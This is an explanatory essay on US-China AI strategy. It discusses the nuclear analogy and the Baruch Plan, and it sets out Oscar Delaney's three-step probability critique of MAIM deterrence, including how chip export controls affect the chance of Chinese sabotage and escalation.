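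A large American lead could make an AI agreement with China harder to reach, if AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. People such as Leopold Aschenbrenner hope instead that a large lead would help the United States obtain better terms.

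Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts that MAIM will work as its authors expect. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
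- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an argument can be weak overall even if each step is more likely than not.

Delaney doubts the first claim because nuclear weapons might still protect China from a superintelligent rival, and because many influential people in China do not expect today's methods to produce superintelligence. He doubts the second because China would fear retaliation and would have no obvious point at which to act. The United States could add computing power gradually and never give Beijing a clear reason to strike. He doubts the third because Washington might think Beijing was bluffing, or might keep training its models in protected or scattered data centers.

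China might also refrain from sabotage because it expects to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. Denying it chips undermines that expectation because, as Delaney points out, China could have the same models and still be unable to compete, with fewer chips to run them on. If a larger gap raised his first two estimates by ten percentage points each, the total would rise from 25% to about 34%. A forced slowdown of American AI would become more likely, but the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down would also rise, from about 17% to 22%.

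Beijing has so far shown little sign of believing that the United States is about to build a superintelligence that could overpower it, so a Chinese attack on American data centers is unlikely to start a war. Such an attack could more easily happen during a war that had begun for other reasons. Delaney observes that striking AI infrastructure on American soil would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.
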